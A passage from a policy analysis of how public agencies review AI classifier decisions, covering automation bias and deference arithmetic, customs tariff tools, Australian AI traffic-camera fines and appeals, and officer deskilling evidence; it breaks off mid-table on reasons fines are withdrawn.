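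The wording of Article 22 may change under the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments the European Commission proposed in November 2025. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, objects in *GDPR position Omnibus* (2026) that the package would stop treating the article as a prohibition with limited exceptions. A draft compromise between national governments seemed to drop this change, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The changes to the GDPR were still before the Council and Parliament in July 2026, and EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus is going on summer break. Your rights are not* (2026) describes the remaining steps.

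Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, and disregard or reverse it. Article 26 requires the agency using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) delayed them. The new date is 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include law enforcement according to the National Law Review. Both articles are in the first three sections of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems, which the delay covers according to the law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*. The GDPR and the Law Enforcement Directive still apply in the meantime.

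Article 14 may not apply to some classifiers. Annex III lists particular police uses, such as assessing the reliability of evidence or the risk that someone will offend, and recognising a type of knife is not obviously one of them. The Act's preamble says that systems for administrative proceedings by tax and customs authorities should not count as high-risk law enforcement systems, so a tariff tool is probably exempt. None of these laws specifies how many errors a reviewer must catch.

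### How deference weakens a second check

In the earlier example of one million items, a classifier flagged 95 unlawful items and about 1,000 lawful ones. An independent second check then confirmed 95% of the unlawful items and 1% of the lawful ones. Suppose the second check is an official who adopts the model's answer in 80% of cases and judges the rest with the same accuracy as before. The numbers of confirmed items are then

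unlawful: 95 × (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.95) ≈ 94

lawful: 1,000 × (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.01) = 802

Only about 10% of the confirmed items are unlawful, compared with 9% before anyone reviewed them.

| Share of cases in which the official defers | Unlawful items confirmed | Lawful items confirmed | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90 | 10 | 90% |
| 1% | 90 | 20 | 82% |
| 10% | 91 | 109 | 45% |
| 50% | 93 | 505 | 15% |
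| 80% | 94 | 802 | 10% |

Most of the loss in precision happens at low levels of deference. An official who defers to the classifier in 8% of cases reduces precision to about 50%, because lawful items in the queue outnumber unlawful ones by more than ten to one. Deference also catches a few unlawful items that a careful official would wrongly clear, but never more than five here.

An official who never deferred would reject 91% of the 1,095 flags. The official who defers 80% of the time rejects only about 199, or 18%, but a manager might still find that rate reassuring because it shows someone overruling the computer.

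The calculation assumes that officials defer equally often on every kind of item. If they defer mainly on difficult cases, the errors they miss will be concentrated among the borderline items that most need a second opinion.

### Experiments on automated advice

Three Dutch experiments, all older than today's AI models, did not find that people deferred more to an algorithm than to a human expert. Participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence about the teacher, and were told that it came from either an algorithm or an expert. The experiments had 605, 904 and 1,345 participants, and everyone in the last group was a civil servant.

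The second experiment did find selective adherence, meaning that participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. This happened whether the prediction came from an algorithm or an expert. The civil servants did not show this pattern, but they took part shortly after a scandal in which Dutch authorities had used a discriminatory algorithm to police childcare benefits, which may have made them more careful.

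These results do not show that reviewers catch errors. If 70% of people follow a wrong prediction whether it comes from an algorithm or an expert, they do not defer more to the algorithm, but most of the errors still get through. An agency needs to know how often reviewers follow wrong predictions, and an experiment that compares two sources of advice is not designed to test whether that rate is acceptable.

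Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, directly tested the effect of wrong advice. In their first experiment, 150 people in Spain judged defendants in three criminal cases, involving a killing, threats and trespassing. For each case, they read seven witness statements. Five pointed clearly to the same verdict, either guilt or innocence, and the other two leaned the same way but were more ambiguous. Participants also saw a wrong assessment, supposedly from an AI system, half of them before making their own judgment and half afterwards. Across two experiments, wrong advice reduced accuracy most when people saw it before judging.

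Agudo and colleagues suggest that the AI's advice acts as an anchor, and that people adjust too little from it. They modelled their experimental task on RisCanvi, a Spanish system that assesses how likely prisoners are to reoffend. Officials see its assessment, then press one button to accept it or another to change it, so they never have to state their own view.

The officials who use RisCanvi reportedly disagree with it only 3.2% of the time, although only 18% of the prisoners it classes as high risk reoffend. These figures suggest that the officials defer too much, but do not prove it. The disagreement rate covers all assessments, not just those of high-risk prisoners. An official could also agree that a prisoner is riskier than most while expecting them not to reoffend.

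Other experiments that Agudo and colleagues review have mixed results. In a study of drug prescribing, errors rose by 56.9% when software wrongly warned that a drug was unsuitable for the patient. In another study, people predicted whether defendants would reoffend, then saw a program's prediction and learned that it was right 68% of the time. Only a minority changed their answers. This second result fits the idea that judging first protects people from bad advice, but knowing that the program was often wrong may also have made them less likely to follow it.

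Evidence from working officials is more encouraging. In *From satisficing to artificing*, Snow interviewed frontline public officials about the algorithmic tools they used. Most combined the tool's advice with their own judgment, some ignored it, and few deferred to it. But interviews are a weak way to detect deference, because people who follow a tool without thinking may not notice that they do.

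*‘Just like I thought’* (2023) tested Dutch police officers with a mock predictive policing system. The officers trusted its recommendations and followed them when they matched their own professional judgment. Such officers would resist a wrong answer that looked odd to them, but accept one that matched a mistake they were already inclined to make. For example, an officer who thinks a small lock knife is legal will not correct a model that classifies it as legal.

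*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) studied workers at an American child welfare hotline, who decide which reports of suspected abuse to investigate. A tool showed them a risk score for each report. They were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, even though they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. They could also compare the score with the report itself, which did not come from the model. A reviewer who sees only the tariff code and the model's summary of a product has no independent evidence to check them against.

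Agudo and colleagues tested laypeople, partly because earlier work had found that professionals behave similarly in such tasks. Researchers are still examining that assumption. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares automation bias and algorithm aversion among people at the United States Military Academy and in the general public. Most of the older experiments also gave people only a score or a verdict, whereas current language models can write a fluent argument for their answers. An agency should therefore run its own test, with its own officials and the model it plans to use.

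### The Korean customs study

Researchers in South Korea worked with the national customs service on a tool that suggests the most likely six-digit tariff codes and produces a document explaining them, which officers can use to check the suggestions. According to Zhang and colleagues, the tool does this by finding past rulings on similar products. Customs officers reason in much the same way, since they are expected to follow precedent.

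*Classification of Goods Using Text Descriptions With Sentences Retrieval* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2021) describes the first version, which handled 265 subheadings. Its top three suggestions included the right code in 95.5% of 129,084 past cases. *Explainable Product Classification for Customs* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2023) extends the tool to 925 difficult subheadings and tests it on 5,000 products from recent classification requests. The top three suggestions included the right code for 93.9% of these products.

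The researchers then had 32 customs experts use the tool. Suggestions with reasons substantially reduced the time and effort the experts needed for a review. On the project's website, the Institute for Basic Science's *Explainable Product Classification Model*, one officer says the tool made suggestions the officer could have missed. Another thinks it could help train new staff.

A third officer said it gave "a rough idea of final decision I had to make". This helps when the suggestions are right, but it can also anchor the officer to wrong ones. At the measured accuracy, none of the three suggestions would be right for about 6% of products, or roughly 300 of the 5,000. An officer who only compares the three suggestions will choose a wrong code for those products.

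The main benefit that Lee and colleagues report is speed, but officers could be faster either because checking is easier or because they check less. An agency repeating the study should include some products for which every suggestion is wrong, and compare how often officers find the right code for those products with and without the tool. If they do equally well on those products and finish sooner on the others, the tool has made review more efficient.

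### Queensland's phone and seatbelt cameras

The Australian state of Queensland uses AI to check photographs of drivers for mobile phones and unfastened seatbelts. An outside company owns the cameras and the AI, under a contract with the state's transport department. The Queensland Audit Office's *Managing the ethical risks of artificial intelligence* (2025) gives the figures for 2024.

| Stage | Number | Share that went on to the next stage |
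|---|---|---|
| Assessments by the AI | 208.4 million | 1.3% |
| Reviews by the company's staff | 2.7 million | 5% |
| Potential offences reviewed by the state revenue office | 137,000 | 83% |
| Fines issued | 114,000 | – |

One photograph can produce both a phone assessment and a seatbelt assessment, so the number of assessments is not the number of drivers. A company employee checks each flagged photograph, which the software crops to protect privacy. Two people at the revenue office then review every case the company refers and decide whether to issue a fine.

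The company's reviewers reject about 95% of the model's flags, so they clearly do not just adopt its answers. The system works more like the parcel filter described earlier, with a low threshold and people to remove the false positives. The auditor explains that sending so many pictures to the company's staff lets them check more of the AI's assessments while the company improves the AI's accuracy. If every fine was correct and the reviewers rejected no correct flags, about 4% of the AI's flags were correct.

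The revenue office's figures are harder to interpret. Its staff rejected about 17% of the cases they received. Careful reviewers would reject that many if about 17% of the referrals were mistakes. But reviewers who accepted 80% of referrals without thinking, as in the example above, would also reject that many if about 84% of the referrals were mistakes. The second explanation is unlikely, because someone at the company has already looked at every picture, but the rejection rate alone does not rule it out.

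The auditor does not report an error rate for either group of reviewers. It can't be worked out from the number of fines, partly because the 114,000 includes fines that the state later withdrew (a later section looks at withdrawn fines in Western Australia). The department's weekly audits check that the AI's results are consistent with human assessments. They can detect cases where the AI and people disagree, but not cases where both mistake an innocent driver's wallet for a phone.

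The auditor mainly criticised the transport department for not doing a full ethical risk assessment. Without one, the department did not know whether it had identified and managed all the risks. It had arranged human review, but still needed to assess how complete and effective its safeguards were. The department agreed to carry out the assessment by the end of 2025.

Two officials at the revenue office will catch more mistakes than one if they judge separately. Suppose each wrongly accepts 10% of mistaken referrals. If their errors are independent and both must agree before a fine goes out, only 1% of mistaken referrals will lead to fines. If the second official sees the first one's answer and always follows it, the figure stays at 10%, and the state is paying for a second review that prevents no mistaken fines.

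### Whether checking costs as much as classifying

IAPS argues in its brief on export controls that checking a classification takes as much work as making one. If so, reviewing every answer saves no work, and a model is useful only if it is reliable enough to work without review.

A simple calculation shows when this is right. Let *m* be the time an official needs to classify an item from scratch, *v* the time needed to check the model's answer, and *q* the share of answers that the official rejects and has to replace. The average time per item with the model is *v* + *qm*, so the model saves time only if

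*v* / *m* < 1 − *q*

If checking an answer takes as long as classifying the product by hand (*v* = *m*), the model never saves time, and every rejected answer adds work. But the model can save time even when checks are fairly slow. Suppose an official takes 30 minutes to classify a product and rejects 36% of the model's codes, which is how often the Chinese customs system disagreed with the benchmark's labels. The model then saves time on average if a check takes less than about 19 minutes.

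How long a check takes depends partly on the answer. An officer confirming that an object is a ninja sword has to verify every element and consider the exceptions, which is about as much work as classifying it. Ruling an object out is quicker because the officer only has to find one element it doesn't meet, for example because its blade is 26 inches long. IAPS's premise is therefore most plausible for the answers that lead to enforcement, where careful checking matters most.

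Tariff codes are hard to check for a different reason. An officer can quickly see that heading 39.19 covers self-adhesive plastic film, but also has to know that no note excludes the product and that no other heading describes it better. The Korean tool's shortlist saves the officer from looking through the other headings, but only if the officer trusts the tool's search. Repeating the search would use up most of the time saved, but an officer who skips it will miss the cases where the right code isn't on the list.

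In Queensland, most of the saving in work comes from pictures that nobody checks. People made 2.7 million first reviews instead of 208.4 million, so the system removes almost 99% of the work even if checking a flagged picture takes as long as examining an unflagged one. In exchange, the state misses offences among the other 205.7 million assessments. Missed offences seem more tolerable for seatbelts than for images of child abuse.

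A check that saves no time can also be worth paying for. Suppose an officer and a model each get 5% of classifications wrong, and their errors are independent. Both will be wrong on about 0.25% of items, and they will disagree on nearly 10%, which a senior officer can then resolve. The agency spends more than it would without the model, but it removes most of the errors. That may be worth the money for a licence to export weapons components, but not for a shipment of phone cases.

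By IAPS's argument, an agency cannot carefully review every case and also save most of the staff time. But the model may not need to be as reliable as a licensing officer before an agency can use it. The agency could check every classification that would allow an export without a licence, and only a random sample of those that would require one, because exporters have good reason to challenge an unnecessary licence requirement.

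### Designing the review

Asking officials to judge before they see the model's answer has the best experimental support. Agudo and colleagues support it with their own results and cite an experiment in which people estimated the chance that defendants would miss court or be arrested before trial. People were most accurate when they made an estimate first and could revise it after seeing the algorithm's. In another experiment, people looked for the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in a meal. Those who answered before seeing the AI's answer did better when the AI was wrong, but they still showed some automation bias.

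This design takes as long as classifying without the model, so it gives up the saving in *v*. It also requires officials who can still classify unaided, which the next section discusses. It is harder to use in a filtering system, because officials who see only flagged items know the model's answer before they look. The agency would have to mix in some unflagged items without identifying them, which would also give it some information about what the model misses.

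A less demanding version asks officials to record only the decisive fact first. For the phone film, an officer could test a sample and record how firmly it sticks before seeing any tariff code. For a sword, the officer could enter the blade's length. If the model's answer depends on a different fact, the software can point out the conflict, and an officer who disagrees with the model has a measurement to rely on.

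An answer is easier to check when the system shows the rule and the evidence behind it, as the Chinese customs system does, provided the reviewer reads them. But a citation can make a weak answer look strong. In a study cited by Zhang and colleagues, two commercial legal research tools gave false information on about 17% and 33% of queries, even though both retrieve real sources. Explanations had no measurable effect on the Dutch police officers' trust in recommendations, so agencies should not expect written reasons alone to change how carefully people review.

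Software can check that a quotation appears in the tariff, but not that it is the relevant one. A model could accurately quote heading 39.19 on self-adhesive film and leave out the explanatory note that limits the heading to permanently tacky shapes. A reviewer who read only the quotation would probably agree with the model. The reviewer's screen should therefore also show the exclusions that apply to the proposed heading, the closest ruling that reached a different result, and the original photograph or product description.

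An agency can plant errors to measure how often officials catch the model's mistakes, a rate the other designs try to improve. It adds items with known answers to the queue, shows some of them with a wrong label presented as the model's, and counts how many of those labels the officials correct. Airports test X-ray screeners similarly, by inserting pictures of weapons into images of ordinary bags.

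In the example of one million items, 20 planted lawful items would be enough to expose the official who defers 80% of the time, who would confirm about 16 of them, while a careful official would probably confirm none. Detecting smaller differences requires a larger test. With 200 planted items, an official who defers in 1% of cases would wrongly confirm about 4, and one who defers in 8% would confirm about 18. This difference is worth detecting because, as the table above shows, precision is 82% with the first official and about 50% with the second.

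The items planted to test officials have to resemble the model's real mistakes. Cases that a court or a supervisor has already overturned are a good source. If the fakes are crude, officials will only learn to recognise fakes. The software must also remove each item before it leads to a fine or a seizure. Officials should know that the test exists, because this is fair and because *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* cites research in which accountability reduced automation bias.

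The same paper cites evidence that time pressure and complex tasks can increase overreliance, so the agency needs to work out staffing before it chooses a threshold. In Queensland, spending ten seconds on each of the 2.7 million flagged assessments would take 7,500 hours a year, and thirty seconds would take 22,500. The agency should test its reviewers at the pace its staffing allows. Recorded times can also reveal reviews that were too short to be genuine, such as a two-second review that required measuring a sword. A long recorded time is weaker evidence that a review was genuine, because the official may have been doing something else.

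The rate at which officials disagree with the model is easy to collect, but also easy to misread without knowing how often the model is wrong. A 3% rate is excellent if the model is wrong 3% of the time and officials are correcting the right cases, but alarming if the model is wrong 30% of the time. The agency can interpret the rate only by comparing it with planted errors, or with a random sample that other experts have classified without seeing the model's answer. Comparing officials who receive similar cases is also useful. If most reject 15% of flags and one rejects 1%, a supervisor should look at that person's files. Breaking the rates down by ethnic group can help reveal selective adherence, if the agency may lawfully collect the data.

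The rate also depends on how much effort it takes to disagree. If officials can accept an answer with one click but need a written explanation and a supervisor's signature to reject it, a tired official will accept. Requiring a short reason for either choice removes the difference in effort. If the agency has divided the definition into questions, the official can accept or reject each answer separately, and the agency can send disagreements about the meaning of "sword" to a lawyer.

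## Keeping officers able to classify without the model

Several of these safeguards work only if officials can classify an item without help. For example, asking for an officer's answer before the model's achieves little if the officer no longer knows why a lock knife isn't an exempt pocketknife. Regular use of a classifier may weaken this knowledge, but the evidence is mixed and comes almost entirely from outside law enforcement.

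### What an agency can lose

An experienced officer may lose a skill without practice, while a recruit who has always had the model may never acquire it. Doctors face the same risks, which *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support*, a paper on medical AI, calls "deskilling" and "never-skilling" respectively. The paper also describes "mis-skilling", or learning the tool's mistakes. For example, an officer who watches a model put every adhesive phone film under heading 39.19 may come to believe that the heading covers them all.

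Agencies also have knowledge that no single officer holds. A customs service builds it up by ruling on hard cases, but its specialists see a hard case only if somebody notices that it is hard and refers it. Suppose a model suggests 3919.90, a subheading for self-adhesive plastics, with high confidence for a film that barely sticks, and the officer accepts. Nobody tests the film or refers it, so the specialists never write the ruling that would have settled later shipments. As the specialists retire, the agency also loses the people who could have retrained everyone else.

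### How practice disappears

The model takes over routine cases first because it handles them well, but officers learn by comparing those cases. Someone who handles fifty films a week notices that some stick to the finger and others don't, and learns that the adhesive matters. An officer who only confirms codes on a screen sees fewer of these differences. When an unusual film arrives, that officer is less sure of the answer and has more reason to follow the model.

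The officer's agreement then becomes weaker evidence that the code is right. In the previous section's example, an officer and a model with independent error rates of 5% were both wrong on only 0.25% of products. Now suppose the officer has come to repeat the model's mistake on half of the products the model gets wrong. Even if the officer's error rate is still 5%, both are now wrong on 2.5% of products, ten times as many as before. Disagreements fall from nearly 10% to 5%, which a manager could mistake for an improvement.

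### Doctors who used AI to find growths

The best-known measurement of skill loss comes from colonoscopy. In late 2021, four Polish clinics introduced AI that marks possible growths on the doctor's screen. Whether the system was on depended on the date, so the doctors still did many examinations without it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared the unaided examinations from the three months before the AI arrived with those from about three months afterwards.

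Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 afterwards. The fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

The study was observational, so something other than the AI may have caused the fall. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, which let the clinics take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. With the AI switched on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, also below their earlier unaided rate. Perhaps the AI only partly made up for lost skill, but a change in patients or workload would produce the same pattern.

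The fall was also uneven. About two-thirds of it came from the five women among the 19 doctors, whose rate dropped from 37.5% to 22.4%. Unusually high rates tend to drift back towards the average on their own, and Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could explain the large falls at the clinics that started highest. They call for randomised trials to check the result. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning from October 2026, found direct evidence of lost skill only in this study.

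A Norwegian trial found no such loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. The table gives the share of examinations in which the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
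|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's rate after removal differed significantly from its rate at the start. Pedersen and colleagues point out that when researchers measured the Polish doctors' unaided work, the doctors were still using AI on other days, so any loss may be temporary. The experienced Norwegian doctors found no more polyps with the AI than without it. They may never have relied on it, in which case removing it would have had little effect. The trial was also too small to rule out a modest effect, since the result for this group is compatible with a fall of about five points.

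*Long-term learning and not deskilling*, a 2025 editorial, describes another study, in which Okumura and colleagues followed doctors at one centre for three years. They found no decline in unaided examinations, and the doctors with the best initial rates improved. However, the research team included developers of the AI, and doctors may improve over three years for reasons other than the AI.

Looking for a growth on a screen is like looking for a flick knife in an X-ray image, but much less like deciding whether a tariff note excludes a product, so these studies provide little evidence about legal reasoning.

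### Experiments on learning with AI

Experiments on learning come closer to legal reasoning, but most involve students or people new to a task, so their results apply more to recruits than to experienced officers.

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) had 52 programmers write code with an unfamiliar software library. Half could use an AI assistant that could write all the code. On a quiz taken afterwards without AI, the AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%, according to Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill needed to check a model's work. The AI group did not finish significantly faster.

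*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) reviews a trial with about 1,000 secondary-school students practising mathematics. Students with access to GPT-4 did 48% better on the practice problems than those without AI, but 17% worse in a later exam that everyone took unaided. Another group had a version that gave hints instead of solutions. They did even better in practice, and their exam results were not detectably worse than those of students who had practised without AI.

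In a four-week experiment reported in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025), 67 people sorted real news items from fake ones with a chatbot that argued for the correct answer. Accuracy rose by 21 points while people used the chatbot. Their unaided accuracy on new items, tested immediately after each session, was 15.3 points lower after the last session than after the first. But their accuracy at the start of each session fell by only 6.8 points, which could be chance, so tiredness or short-term reliance may explain much of the 15.3-point decline. The experiment had no comparison group that never used AI, so it could not separate these causes.

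Other experiments found that AI helped people learn. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar technical topic and write an essay about it. Students allowed to use AI scored 6.7 points higher than the others on a test taken without it, and 5.1 points higher a week later. Those who used AI mainly for explanations kept their gains, while those who had it draft their essays lost the improvement in essay quality once they had to write alone. Because students chose how to use AI, these last two groups may have differed from the start.

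In a study of about 100 law students, one group used AI to work out a legal rule from a set of sources. Minnesota Law's *Research Insights* reports that this group later did better at applying the rule to a client's problem, when nobody had AI. Applying a rule in this way is close to what a customs officer does with a tariff heading. But Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?* explains that the students could consult their earlier memos during the later task, so the AI group had better notes. On a closed-book test, which is more informative about what the students had learned, the AI group did no worse.

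It also seems to matter whether people form their own judgment before they consult the AI. In *Borrowed or kept?*, researchers told some participants in a writing task to adopt an AI's output and others to commit to their own position before consulting it. When they worked without AI twenty minutes later, those who had adopted its output reasoned worse than people who had never used it, but those who had committed first did not. Asking officers to judge before they see the model's answer may therefore protect their skills as well as reduce anchoring.

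### What a study of officers would have to measure

No published study seems to have measured whether customs officers lose skill after they start using a classifier. *Customs tariff classification and the use of assistive technologies* notes that expertise in classification usually takes many years of training and practice, which suggests that an agency could lose a lot if its officers' skills declined.

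The evidence on police considered here has the same gap. *Will AI tools make better police officers?* (Karanasios, 2026) attributes officers' quick pattern recognition to training and years of real incidents, but does not measure any decline in that skill. The article also describes how West Midlands Police relied on false information from Microsoft Copilot, including a football match that never took place, in a decision to keep an Israeli club's fans away from a game. The officers clearly trusted the tool too much, but they might have been just as poor at checking information before they had the tool.

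Trattner (2026), in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*, proposes a design for studying people who check factual claims, and it would suit customs officers too. An agency would randomly assign officers to classify products with or without the model for several months. After a break, both groups would classify new products without AI, using the same tariff, legal notes and rulings. The effect of working with the model is then

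later unaided accuracy of the model group − later unaided accuracy of the group that practised without it

The officers should also take an unaided test at the start. Otherwise, a gap between the groups could mean that one group improved while the other stayed the same. Comparing officers' scores with and without the model can't replace this first test, because an officer who gets 90% of codes right with the model and 75% without it has lost no skill if they scored 75% before the model was introduced.

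The test should include products that the model gets wrong. If officers who have worked with the model make its mistakes more often than officers who haven't, they have learned those mistakes. For the test to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in accuracy from 80% to 75%, each group would need to make about 1,100 classifications, such as 20 by each of 55 officers. The number needed would be higher in practice because answers from the same officer are not independent.

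### Which skills are worth keeping

Officers without tools are also inconsistent. In the Norwegian trial, the experienced doctors' detection rates before they had AI ranged from 11.6% to 37.3%, although they saw different patients. Three people with relevant training barely agreed on which posts Greek hate speech law covers. An agency that gives all its officers the same model may treat importers more equally, but the model's errors are equally consistent, so a second officer is less likely to catch them.

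Some skills may be worth losing. In a letter that shares its title with the Polish study it discusses, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that doctors who put less effort into scanning for growths can put more into exposing the whole bowel lining and deciding what to do next. They compare this shift to the use of calculators and autopilot, and think it becomes unsafe only when institutions fail to preserve the abilities people need if the AI fails or misleads them. The letter has no measurements showing that the doctors got better at anything else.

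It probably doesn't matter if a customs officer forgets heading numbers. But to reject a wrong code, the officer has to know that a tariff note may exclude the product, work out which fact decides the case, and recognise when the law is unsettled. Before introducing a model, the agency should list the steps that officers must still be able to do without it.

A tool might also teach these skills. In a trial Fan describes, 968 people practised empathic communication while an AI assessed their attempts, and most of the skills measured improved considerably. A customs version could let a recruit choose a code, then point out a note the recruit had missed. Only marking the answer seems to teach less, since the less experienced Norwegian doctors found more polyps with AI but kept no significant gain after it was removed. The Korean customs tool shows officers reasons and past rulings, which may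 teach more, but its developers measured the time it saved, not what officers learned.

### Practical measures and their costs

The simplest measure is to have officers classify a share of cases without the model. Suppose the model cuts the average time per product from 30 minutes to 20, and an officer handles 1,000 products a year. Classifying 10% of them unaided would add about 17 hours of work a year. Choosing these cases at random would give officers practice with the ordinary variety of goods. They should learn the correct code after each case, because someone who practises without feedback can repeat the same mistake for years.

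Nobody knows what share of cases officers must classify without the model to keep their skill. After the Polish clinics introduced AI, doctors still did 47% of their examinations without it. If the decline in their skill was real, even that much unaided work did not prevent it.

Periodic blind tests, in which officers classify products with known codes without seeing a model's answer, can show whether the chosen share is working. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend auditing performance with and without AI separately. A logic-puzzle experiment in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and Fu, 2026) supports this, because people's results with AI overestimated how well they did after it was removed.

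A blind test of 20 products takes each officer about ten hours, and experts also have to prepare the answers. An individual score of 80% still has a margin of error of about 18 points, so the agency should use the results to judge an office or a training programme, not one person. If an office does well on the blind test but accepts the planted errors described in the previous section, its officers have the knowledge to classify correctly and probably need more time or better incentives to use that knowledge.

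The agency can preserve institutional knowledge by rotating officers through the unit that writes rulings. The unit will work more slowly while its specialists explain their reasoning, and the officers' own offices will have to cover for them. The agency should also count the cases officers refer to the unit. If referrals halve after the agency adopts the model while the mix of goods stays the same, officers are probably missing hard cases.

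Recruits can learn to classify before they get access to the model. With the same figures, a recruit who classifies the first 500 products unaided needs about 83 extra hours. The right number of products is unknown. The Norwegian trial admitted only doctors who had already done at least 100 colonoscopies, but its researchers did not test other minimums. Seniority is a poor guide to who is ready for access, because an officer with twenty years' experience of textiles may be a beginner with chemicals. An agency could therefore grant access separately for each part of the tariff.

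Finally, the agency needs a plan for outages. An office staffed for 20 minutes per product with the model can clear only two-thirds of its usual work if each product takes 30 minutes without it, even if its officers have lost no skill. The plan should state which goods can wait, which officers can classify the rest, and where they can find an offline copy of the tariff and rulings.

Officers may also work less well than usual if the model suddenly becomes unavailable. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), 354 people worked through fraction problems, about half of them with AI. The researchers then removed the AI without warning, and the group that had used it did worse on the next three problems than the people who had worked alone. Agencies could measure this effect among officers by removing the model for one unannounced day each year, though this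 would create a day's backlog.

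## Giving reasons and hearing challenges

Even an agency with skilled officers and careful reviewers will act on some wrong classifications. The affected person often knows something that would show the mistake, such as how firmly a phone film sticks, or that a passenger had just reached for a dropped toy. The person needs six things to use that knowledge.

| What the person needs | What it makes possible |
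|---|---|
| Notice that the agency used a model | Asking how often the model makes this kind of mistake |
| The legal element that the agency found | Answering the right point, such as whether the belt was unfastened or only out of place |
| The evidence | Comparing the photograph or test result with what happened |
| A reviewer who has not seen the first answer | A fresh judgment instead of a confirmation |
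| Time | Finding records, a witness or a lawyer before the right to object expires |
| An affordable route | Objecting for less than the penalty costs |

If one of these is missing, the others may be useless. A driver who can see the photograph but would lose a day's wages by going to court may pay the fine. Agencies then count the fine as accepted, and sometimes treat the payment as evidence that the system is accurate.

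### Seatbelt fines in Western Australia

Western Australia's AI cameras photograph the inside of cars from above to detect mobile phone use and incorrectly worn seatbelts. The state sent only cautions for the first eight months and began issuing fines on 8 October 2025. According to the WA Government's *Safety cameras*, software examines every image and permanently deletes those without a suspected offence. At least two people independently check each remaining image before the state issues a fine.

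4X4 Australia reports that seatbelt fines start at 550 Australian dollars. Drivers also receive demerit points and can lose their licence as a result. Drivers are responsible for their passengers' belts as well as their own.

Legal Aid WA's *Infringement notices* explains that the recipient has 28 days to pay, ask for a review or choose a court hearing, and can view the picture online. But the authorities have warned that reviews may take up to 20 business days, or four weeks. Unless the department allows extra time, a driver who waits for the result could miss the deadline for choosing court. WA Government's *Traffic infringements* explains that drivers lose the right to a hearing if they pay even part of the fine, and cannot stop the court process once they start it.

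Deleting pictures that show no offence protects privacy, but it can destroy evidence. If a passenger's belt slipped for a moment, a picture from an earlier camera on the same trip might show it in the right place, but the state would already have erased that picture.

When a driver requests a review, an official looks at the image again, according to a department spokesperson's statement reported by the motoring site WhichCar. If the official knows that the image is under review, they also know that colleagues have already found an offence in it. The department could avoid this by mixing disputed images, unmarked, into the queue of new ones.

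### What 4% and 60% measure

Between 8 October 2025 and 17 April 2026, the state issued 53,890 seatbelt fines. Drivers asked for reviews of 3,381, and the department cancelled 2,043. Bunch reports in *AI-camera traffic fines withdrawn after drivers appeal* that the road safety minister, Reece Whitby, pointed out that this was less than 4% of all fines and said that the "vast majority" were accurate. Critics instead divided the cancellations by the number of reviews, which gives 60%.

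Neither figure is the error rate. The 4% is based on the assumption that all 50,509 unchallenged fines were correct, but people also pay fines they think are wrong. *WA drivers reeling after passengers caught out by AI-powered safety cameras* (Wynne, 2026) reports that one young driver who lost her licence for three months over a passenger's belt could not afford to challenge the penalty. The 60% covers only people who thought a challenge was worth the trouble, and they probably had better grounds than most. Both figures also depend on counting every cancelled fine as a mistake, though the department may have cancelled some out of leniency.

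Suppose *a* is the share of cancelled fines that were truly wrong, *b* the share of fines that were wrong but survived a review, and *c* the share of unchallenged fines that were wrong. Then

number of wrong fines = 2,043*a* + 1,338*b* + 50,509*c*

Nobody has published *a*, *b* or *c*. If 50% of the cancelled fines, 10% of those upheld on review and 1% of the unchallenged ones were wrong, the error rate was 3.1%. If 5% of the unchallenged fines were wrong instead, it was 6.8%. The result depends mostly on the unchallenged fines, so the department would have to re-examine a random sample of them to learn the true rate.

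The share of cancelled fines can also change while the cameras stay the same. By about September 2026, the state had issued more than 81,000 seatbelt fines and drivers had overturned about 5,700, or 7%, according to a later WhichCar report. Since April, there had been roughly one more cancellation for every seven new fines. Some of those cancellations must have been for older fines, and publicity may have encouraged more people to object, so the rise is weak evidence that the cameras had become less accurate.

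Queensland has published even less about its own cameras. In Queensland Parliament's *Question on Notice No. 81* (2025), a member asked for the system's false positive rate and the share of fines that drivers had contested successfully, but the minister's answer gave neither figure.

### Why officials withdrew the fines

A fine can be cancelled for at least four reasons, and only one of them is that the software and its human checkers misread the picture.

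| Reason | Example | Was the belt out of place? |
|---|---|---|
| Misrecognition | A pale belt blends into a white top | No |
| Exemption | A passenger has a medical exemption | Yes, but lawfully |
| Leniency | A driver collects several fines before the first notice arrives | Yes |
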